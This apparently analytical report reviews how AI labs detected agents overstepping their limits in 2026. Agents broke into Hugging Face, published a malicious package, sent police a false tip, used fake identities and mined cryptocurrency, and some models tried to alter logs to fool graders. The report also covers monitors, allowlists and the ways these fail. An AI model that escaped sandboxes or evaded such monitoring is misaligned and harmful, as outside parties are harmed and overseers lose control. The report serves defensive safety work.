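OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has tightened its networks and extended a reasoning monitor that it believes would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. On 27 June, the evaluation kept running although the responders knew that the alert was real. Now, when the monitor pages the safety, security and research teams, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

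### What Hugging Face detected

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on Thursday 16 July and gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week". The first confirmed disclosure of data from its servers was early on Saturday 11 July, so detection took between two and five days.

Hugging Face detected the compromise through behavioural anomaly detection. It uses a language model to separate notable signals from daily noise in its security telemetry (routine records of activity on its systems), and says that correlating several of these signals revealed the compromise. This is probably the clearest public success for anomaly detection against an AI agent, although Hugging Face has not said how many false alarms the system normally raises or when the first relevant signal arrived.

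The detector had many events to correlate. The company's later timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. An agent that sends one question to an outside model may leave a single event, leaving a system of this kind nothing to correlate.

One improvement Hugging Face announced is that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a signal may have waited over the weekend. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Three dates are too few to establish a pattern, but agents keep working on weekends, when a lab's most experienced responders are mostly off duty.

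Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was behind the intrusion, but it did not know whose. Its records contained an OpenAI hostname, but Hugging Face established the connection only after an exchange with OpenAI. A victim's logs can show which machine the traffic came from without showing whether that machine belongs to the attacker or is one the attacker has taken over.

During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with commercial language models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. A lab might want to decide before an incident which models its responders may use, since an investigator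 in a hurry has a good reason to send very sensitive material to an outside provider.

### Anthropic's search through old evaluations

No security tool alerted Anthropic to its own incidents. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). The review began on 23 July with 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts that day and then stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July, it had identified three incidents.

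These were the three break-ins described earlier, which came from the misconfigured test environment of a partner, Irregular. The earliest incidents dated from April, so between 85 and 114 days had passed, although finding them took only about a day once somebody looked.

The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. If someone had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

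1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%.

Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often a common fault occurs, but it will usually miss something this rare.

Both companies believed that the environments had no internet access, so an alarm for any connection to a public address would have shown that something was wrong, without a baseline or a classifier. Presumably nobody was watching for such connections. In one incident the model scanned about 9,000 targets, which resembles the activity that set off OpenAI's alert on 27 June. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an alarm in the first hour would have left at least nine hours to stop them. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

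Defenders outside the two companies noticed very little. In one incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had installed it. This was the fastest response in any of these cases, but it did not alert Anthropic to what its model was doing. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions.

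The first search missed the fourth incident because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. That incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, six to eight months later, after gathering material for METR.

Anthropic took several more weeks to interpret what it had found. In July, it described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw, and concluded that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. A complete transcript is much better evidence than a connection log, but a company can still misread it.

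### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another group of what it called unintended actions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the most widely reported one. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page about an unsolved homicide had a tip form, which the model filled in as if it were a possible witness and submitted.

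The police department dates the tip to 18 July. Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The recipients hadn't noticed the tip either, because the notification email had gone to a spam folder. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

This case is relevant to unsanctioned model calls because a filter on destinations or volume would not have stopped it. The agent was allowed to visit live websites, and the message was only about 200 characters long, a hundredth of the size of the 20 KB model request in the earlier example. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Blocking all requests that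 submit information would have stopped the message, as it would most model calls, but it would also have prevented many of the tasks that the test was meant to generate.

Anthropic's earlier search of about 481 million transcripts had not led the company to the tip. The search may have left this run out, or the reviewing model may have rated it less serious. Either is understandable, because internet access was a warning sign only in evaluations that were meant to be offline.

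Bot Mutiny reports that the Claude models in the disclosure also exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to get data that was available only for a fee. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) adds that they filed visa forms. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some of this happened during internal use and not only in tests. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

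### When unusual traffic came first

In two other cases, network monitoring gave the first signal. One involved the cryptocurrency-mining agent mentioned earlier, which appeared during the training of Alibaba's ROME model. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on that model, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers early one morning. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and others looked like mining traffic. An agent had also opened a remote-access connection to an outside address.

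The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured outbound rule or an outside intruder. The violations then recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the odd traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs recorded it starting the actions that caused the traffic.

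The firewall worked well in this case, giving the team a first warning that the training curves had not. But its log did not identify the run responsible, so the researchers had to infer it from a pattern of times. If each run had had its own identity in the log, they could have looked it up. They give no dates, so it is unclear how long the inference took.

The other case is the UK AI Security Institute's test, described earlier, of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. Anthropic points out that this environment, unlike Irregular's, had internet access on purpose. This case therefore suggests that traffic monitoring can sometimes detect misconduct even when an agent is allowed online, at least if the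 agent is active enough to look unusual.

### Detection times compared

The table gives the time from the start of each event until somebody responsible recognised it. Where people saw a signal but did not understand it, the table gives both the time until they saw the signal and the time until the event was recognised.

| Incident | First signal | Time to detection | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
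| OpenAI: message board and internet access, May | Direct observation | Board seen within about two weeks; still unknown to security leaders about 40 days later | An internal research or engineering team |
| OpenAI: takeover of the package service, 26 June | Port-sweep alert | About 1 day to the alert, 9 days to recognition | On-call responders |
| OpenAI: renewed internet access and break-in, from 8 July | Identity-related alert | 11.5 days to the alert, 12 days to the link with Hugging Face | Security responders |
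| Hugging Face: the same break-in, from 11 July | AI-assisted anomaly detection | 2–5 days | Hugging Face's staff |
| Anthropic: three incidents at a partner, earliest in April | Transcript search | 85–114 days for the earliest | Anthropic's staff |
| Anthropic: incident at the same partner, January | Transcripts gathered for METR | 6–8 months | Anthropic's staff |
| Anthropic: false police tip, 18 July | Test logs | 72 days | Anthropic's staff |
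| UK AI Security Institute: test of outside models | Unusual traffic | Not published | The institute's staff |
| Alibaba: training of ROME | Firewall alerts | Not published | The training team |

Excluding the two cases with no published time, every delay of more than two months was in an incident where no security tool alerted the company. In the incidents at Irregular, a basic alarm would probably have worked, but nobody had set one up for the one thing that mattered, so the long delays don't show that the tools would have failed. By contrast, it is hard to name a conventional network tool that would have singled out the police tip.

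The OpenAI rows show a different weakness. OpenAI's tools produced a usable alert within a day of the June takeover, and the nine-day delay came from how people decided to respond. A more sensitive detector would not have improved that decision, and might have made it worse by producing more of the alerts that responders had learned to explain away.

The length of a delay also doesn't show how much harm was done. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did most of their damage in under three days, so even the shortest published recognition time would have been too long to prevent much of it. The false tip went unread for ten weeks and apparently affected no investigation.

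### Incidents missing from the record

These cases cannot give a detection rate, because nobody can count the incidents that everyone missed. They also make detection look faster than it is, because the incidents that take longest to detect are the last to be recorded. If an incident happened on 1 October and the lab took 72 days to notice it, as Anthropic did with the police tip, the lab would find out on 12 December, and any table compiled in early December would omit it.

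The record also depends on what companies choose to publish. In September, the office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered a question about how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers. Most of the incidents above come from training and evaluations. Employees' everyday use of agents may produce fewer incidents, or companies may disclose fewer of them. Other AI companies have reported their own incidents, so the table is not a complete list. The record may improve, since Stan reports that the White House now requires disclosure.

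None of the agents in these incidents is known to have tried to copy a model's weights out of a lab, so the alarms on outbound volume that should catch such an attempt have had no public test against a real one. None is known to have handed its work to an outside model either, except possibly the OpenAI agent that reached a chatbot through the name-lookup service. Most of the agents that security tools caught were scanning networks, taking over accounts or mining cryptocurrency, which security teams were looking for before they had agents to watch.

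## Combining network detection with oversight of the agent

Alibaba's researchers traced their odd traffic to an agent by comparing the firewall's timestamps with their training records. A lab can set up this comparison before an incident.

### Safeguards that assume an untrustworthy agent

AI control means arranging safeguards that should hold even if the model is untrustworthy. Alignment training tries to make a model behave well, but people who work on control don't assume that this training has worked. They ask what an agent could do if it misbehaved and whether anybody would stop it in time. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, similarly advises developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

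Labs are least sure of their safeguards when a model's misalignment is unknown and pervades its behaviour, which is the case that control is meant for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated in this case, compared with "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment behind it is known or appears only in certain contexts.

The same report distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, and reversible threats from irreversible ones. Nobody can recall a copy of the weights, or a prompt that has reached another company's server, so monitoring after the fact is poor protection against either unless something else blocks the first attempt.

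### What each kind of record shows

Network tools record where data went and how much was sent, without relying on the agent's account of itself. If an agent writes that its surroundings are simulated, a proxy log will still show a connection to a real address. A transcript monitor can assess what the agent was trying to do and act before any connection is made.

| Event | Network evidence | Transcript evidence |
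|---|---|---|
| An agent copies weight files to an outside address | Strong, because of the volume | Strong, if a monitor reads that run |
| An agent calls a provider missing from its allowlist | Strong, because the proxy refuses and logs it | The command, and often the reason for it |
| An agent uses an approved provider for a forbidden purpose | Weak, unless the gateway keeps the text | Often the only sign of the purpose |
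| An intruder leaks weights from an inference server | Outbound volume and replayed outputs | None, because no agent took part |
| An agent runs where no transcript monitor is active | Unaffected | None |

The PostTrainBench agent is an example of the third case. It acknowledged the rule in writing before breaking it, so a monitor that read the whole transcript would have had both the rule and the breach in its input.

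OpenAI's monitors examine an agent's reasoning, actions and the order of those actions. They look for signs of deception, data exfiltration and attempts to get around safeguards, among other things. Before the July incident, OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on employees' coding agents rather than research workloads, where the incident happened. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

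A lab can also check its network records against the agent's transcripts. Every connection from a sandbox should have a cause in the transcript of the run that made it. If it doesn't, the transcript may be incomplete, or something other than the agent's recorded tools may have opened the connection. If the transcript contains a request to an outside model but the proxy has no entry for it, the request either failed early or took a route that the proxy does not cover. The match will be loose, since a single installation command can open dozens of connections. Both records must also identify the run.

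This check works only if agents cannot edit the records. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to fool automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read, and the models were very explicit about these attempts in their reasoning. This is encouraging, but a successful attempt would be harder to observe.

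Anthropic asks the partners who test the cybersecurity skills of its pre-release models to use a monitor that covers the model's thinking, actions and network activity. If a run goes beyond what the exercise allows, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

The combination matters most where agents need the internet. In the test that went wrong, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access, so it could not treat every connection as a violation. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute tightened its internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It was then able to resume most of its evaluations around the end of September.

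### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that a lab has three detectors, such as a proxy, an anomaly detector and a transcript monitor, and that each misses 20% of unsanctioned model calls. If their failures are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8%. If all three miss exactly the same calls, the share is 20%, and the second and third detectors add nothing.

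Real systems probably fall between these figures. Suppose that 5% of calls are invisible to all three detectors, perhaps because they come from machines that nobody has connected to the monitoring system. Each detector still misses 20% overall, so it must miss a share q of the remaining calls, where

0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.2,

which gives q ≈ 0.158. If the failures on those remaining calls are independent, all three detectors miss

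0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4%. A shared blind spot covering one call in twenty has made the combined system nearly seven times worse than the independent calculation suggested. A fourth detector with the same blind spot would reduce the figure only to about 5.1%. The lab would do much better to find the unmonitored machines.

If each detector is strong where the others are weak, together they can also miss fewer calls than they would if their misses were independent. In the best case, no call escapes all three. This is the main reason to combine network and transcript evidence instead of buying a second product of the same kind.

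The 20% in this example is invented, because labs do not publish detection rates for unsanctioned model calls. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. A lab can measure how often its detectors miss the same events by staging harmless tests. If it stages 500, it should expect about four to escape all three detectors if their failures are independent, and about 27 if they share a blind spot like the one above. Investigating the events that all three missed would be more useful than calculating each detector's average detection rate.

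### Why detectors miss the same events

Shared infrastructure is one cause. If the proxy, the sensors on host machines and the transcript store all send their records through a single logging service, an agent that takes over that service may cut off all three sets of records. This is a realistic concern, since the secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI concluded that prevention, detection and mitigation each need several independent controls, and that a lab should expect models to attack those controls. The US agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. A service that exists for only one run cannot carry a fault or a message from one agent to the next.

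If one administrator's account can change both the firewall rules and the transcript monitor's settings, whoever obtains it can get past both defenses at once. The lab can give each system its own administrators and remove standing access that nobody needs. Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts, both human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

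A monitor may also be the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, and misjudge a situation in the same way. METR's investigators faced this problem in August. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that they had six days to study the July incident and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than 70,000 messages and files. One of those agents had taken part in the hack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that they did not believe it had deceived them but could not confirm this. Network records can help because investigators can check a model's summary against them.

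Detectors can also fail together when people set them up on the same mistaken assumption. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four cases in which a misconfiguration connected models to the internet in an environment that was supposed to be offline. The false belief that the environment was offline probably undermined the network monitoring, the transcript monitoring and the models' own restraint.

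Gaps in coverage are less dramatic but may be more common. METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in October and found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has since fixed. As Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported, METR also estimated that the system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. If a monitor catches 80% of the misconduct it reads, and misconduct is equally common in the rest of the traffic, coverage of 75% reduces the overall detection rate to

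0.75 × 0.8 = 60%.

At 94% coverage it is about 75%. Egress filtering helps with the uncovered traffic only if the two systems have different gaps. For example, an engineer who sets up a new cluster in a hurry may leave out both systems.

Monitoring can also lapse without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological risks, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. That classifier does not monitor egress, but a transcript monitor or firewall rule could lapse in the same way. Regular test events would reveal such a gap within days.

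### From alert to stop

Anthropic's classifier for its internal cybersecurity evaluations acts earliest, because it blocks a flagged action before the command runs. It flags attempts to escape, aggressive probing of the environment, and unexpected internet access.

Only this kind of block, or a proxy that refuses the connection, can keep the data inside when an agent calls an outside model, because a 20 KB request leaves in a fraction of a millisecond. After that, the lab can still prevent further calls, revoke the access key and perhaps persuade the provider to delete its copy.

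Blocking is more complicated during training because the model learns from the consequences. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. Anthropic therefore modified the version of the classifier it uses in training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

Anthropic found that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The company tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its thinking, which would make a transcript monitor less useful. Network logs would still record such a model's traffic, but a model trained behind a filter could also learn which connections the filter blocks.

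OpenAI's procedure is slower than an automatic block but covers a wider range of behaviour. Its reasoning monitors notify security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes after the concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment, and under the rule adopted after the July incident, they must pause it unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

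Taken together, the two limits allow up to an hour between the monitor's finding and a pause. That would have been a large improvement on 19 July, when responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluations. It is still a long time for some kinds of theft. Over the one-gigabit connection in the earlier example, an hour is enough to send

0.125 GB per second × 3,600 seconds = 450 GB,

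or 45% of a one-terabyte weight file. A limit on outbound volume that cuts the connection automatically would work better in that case.

The more important change is that responders now need a reason to let an evaluation continue. Previously they needed a reason to stop it, and on 27 June they decided they had none. Under the new rule, staff who are tired or unsure what an agent was doing will pause the job by default. OpenAI is also working on infrastructure that terminates an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

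OpenAI describes this rule as part of its reasoning monitoring. It is still developing a framework of escalation triggers that would also cover security signals, including attempts to cross a network boundary. It makes sense to apply the same deadline to both, since the port-sweep alert in June came from a security tool. A lab could also pause a run automatically when both kinds of evidence appear together, for example when the proxy refuses a connection to a model provider and the transcript monitor flags the same minute of that run. Independent detectors should rarely flag harmless work at the same time, so the interruptions should be bearable.

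### Whether the monitor would have caught the July incident

OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. On that timeline, a pause an hour after the page would have come at least 23 hours before the breach.

OpenAI made this estimate itself, after it had learned what the agents had done and used that knowledge to improve its searches for such behaviour. The deployed monitor may have benefited from the same work, which would make the July transcripts a fairly easy test. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many other pages the security team would have received that week. The estimate also covers only the page, not the decision that follows it.

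OpenAI's tests of Codex's auto-review mode provide some supporting evidence. In this mode, a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run from the incident that OpenAI tested. Auto-review is a different safeguard from the reasoning monitor, but OpenAI tested both on the same incident.

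A simple network rule could have given even more warning. The agents reached a public bug-tracking page just after midnight on 8 July, three days before the first data left Hugging Face. The package service needed to connect to software libraries but not to a bug tracker, so an allowlist on its outbound connections might have blocked the request or raised an alarm. This judgement also benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that incidents in which agents break no network rule make a stronger case for reasoning monitors than this one does.

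### If transcripts become less informative

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. If that continues, labs will have to rely more on evidence that does not depend on what the agent writes, including network records.

Network records cannot replace transcripts because they contain very little information about why an agent made a call. The lab can partly compensate with a rule that each run may contact only the outside models declared for it, through one gateway and one account. Any other call is then a violation, regardless of its purpose. An approved call with a forbidden purpose would still be hard to detect, and would become harder to detect as the agent's reasoning became less informative.

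METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives a different reason for caution. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

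METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR judged the overall risk and did not measure any network tool. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR's conclusions did not change while Anthropic checked the text.

Even so, METR's explanation applies to network detection too. Security tools caught agents in 2026 partly because the agents were noisy. They swept ports, overloaded a service and left thousands of events for an anomaly detector to correlate. More capable agents may get the same results with much less activity. Cotra told Axios that a lab can harden its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable six months later, and called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle".

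As agents become more careful, anomaly detection may become less effective along with transcript monitoring, because it depends on an agent behaving unusually. An allowlist is less affected because it blocks unlisted destinations however discreet the agent is. It fails if the agent finds a flaw in the filter or an indirect path around it, which better models are also more likely to do. The lab therefore has to keep testing the boundary with models at least as capable as those inside it, since a good record against last year's agents is weak evidence that the boundary will hold against the next ones.

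### What official guidance and standards require

The joint US guidance from October comes closest to covering unsanctioned model calls. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI, which it terms "super intelligence." CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the document as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

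The agencies advise developers to limit agents' network access with a strict allowlist where possible, and to route any remaining access through a monitored gateway. They also advise developers to map and restrict unauthorised communication, particularly channels for copying model weights or "performing unmonitored model inference". The quoted phrase would cover an agent that secretly runs the lab's own model, and can reasonably be read to include calls to an external model.

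The guidance also defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these actions compromise the policies or controls that define its task or keep it under human oversight. Its examples include unauthorised communication with an outside party, so a serious unsanctioned model call would qualify. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. A lab might record a refused connection to a model provider as a near-miss, which would give it a reason to investigate blocked calls.

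An agent's action does not count as uninstructed if an outsider manipulated the agent into it. If an outsider tricks an agent into sending code to an external model, the lab would have to treat that as an ordinary security incident. A manipulated call and an uninstructed one can look identical in a network log, so responders may need the agent's transcript to know which procedure applies.

Other practices concern the response to an incident. Developers should build ways to terminate agents rapidly, set severity criteria in advance, run drills and create a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes practices that run from preparation to recovery and reporting, including verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. The containment practice addresses a failure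 that has already happened, as OpenAI's agents were back online less than 47 hours after the company rebuilt the package service in July.

NIST is also likely to revise its wider guidance. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updates to NIST's incident response guidelines as future work, along with monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing incident information.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, an influential 2024 standard from the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker a lab should be able to stop. These range from amateurs at the first level to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at the fifth. To protect against such states, it recommends physical limits on bandwidth between networks that hold weights and the outside world. The third level covers insider threats, but the levels describe human attackers and institutions.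 A lab that uses them therefore has to decide which level of attacker its agents resemble, and revise that decision as the agents improve.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes security measures against insider threats that explicitly cover exfiltration or sabotage by models. It gives sandboxes around models as an example, and suggests limiting the output rate of software that can access unreleased weights. These measures suit weight exfiltration better than small external model calls, which would stay under almost any rate limit.
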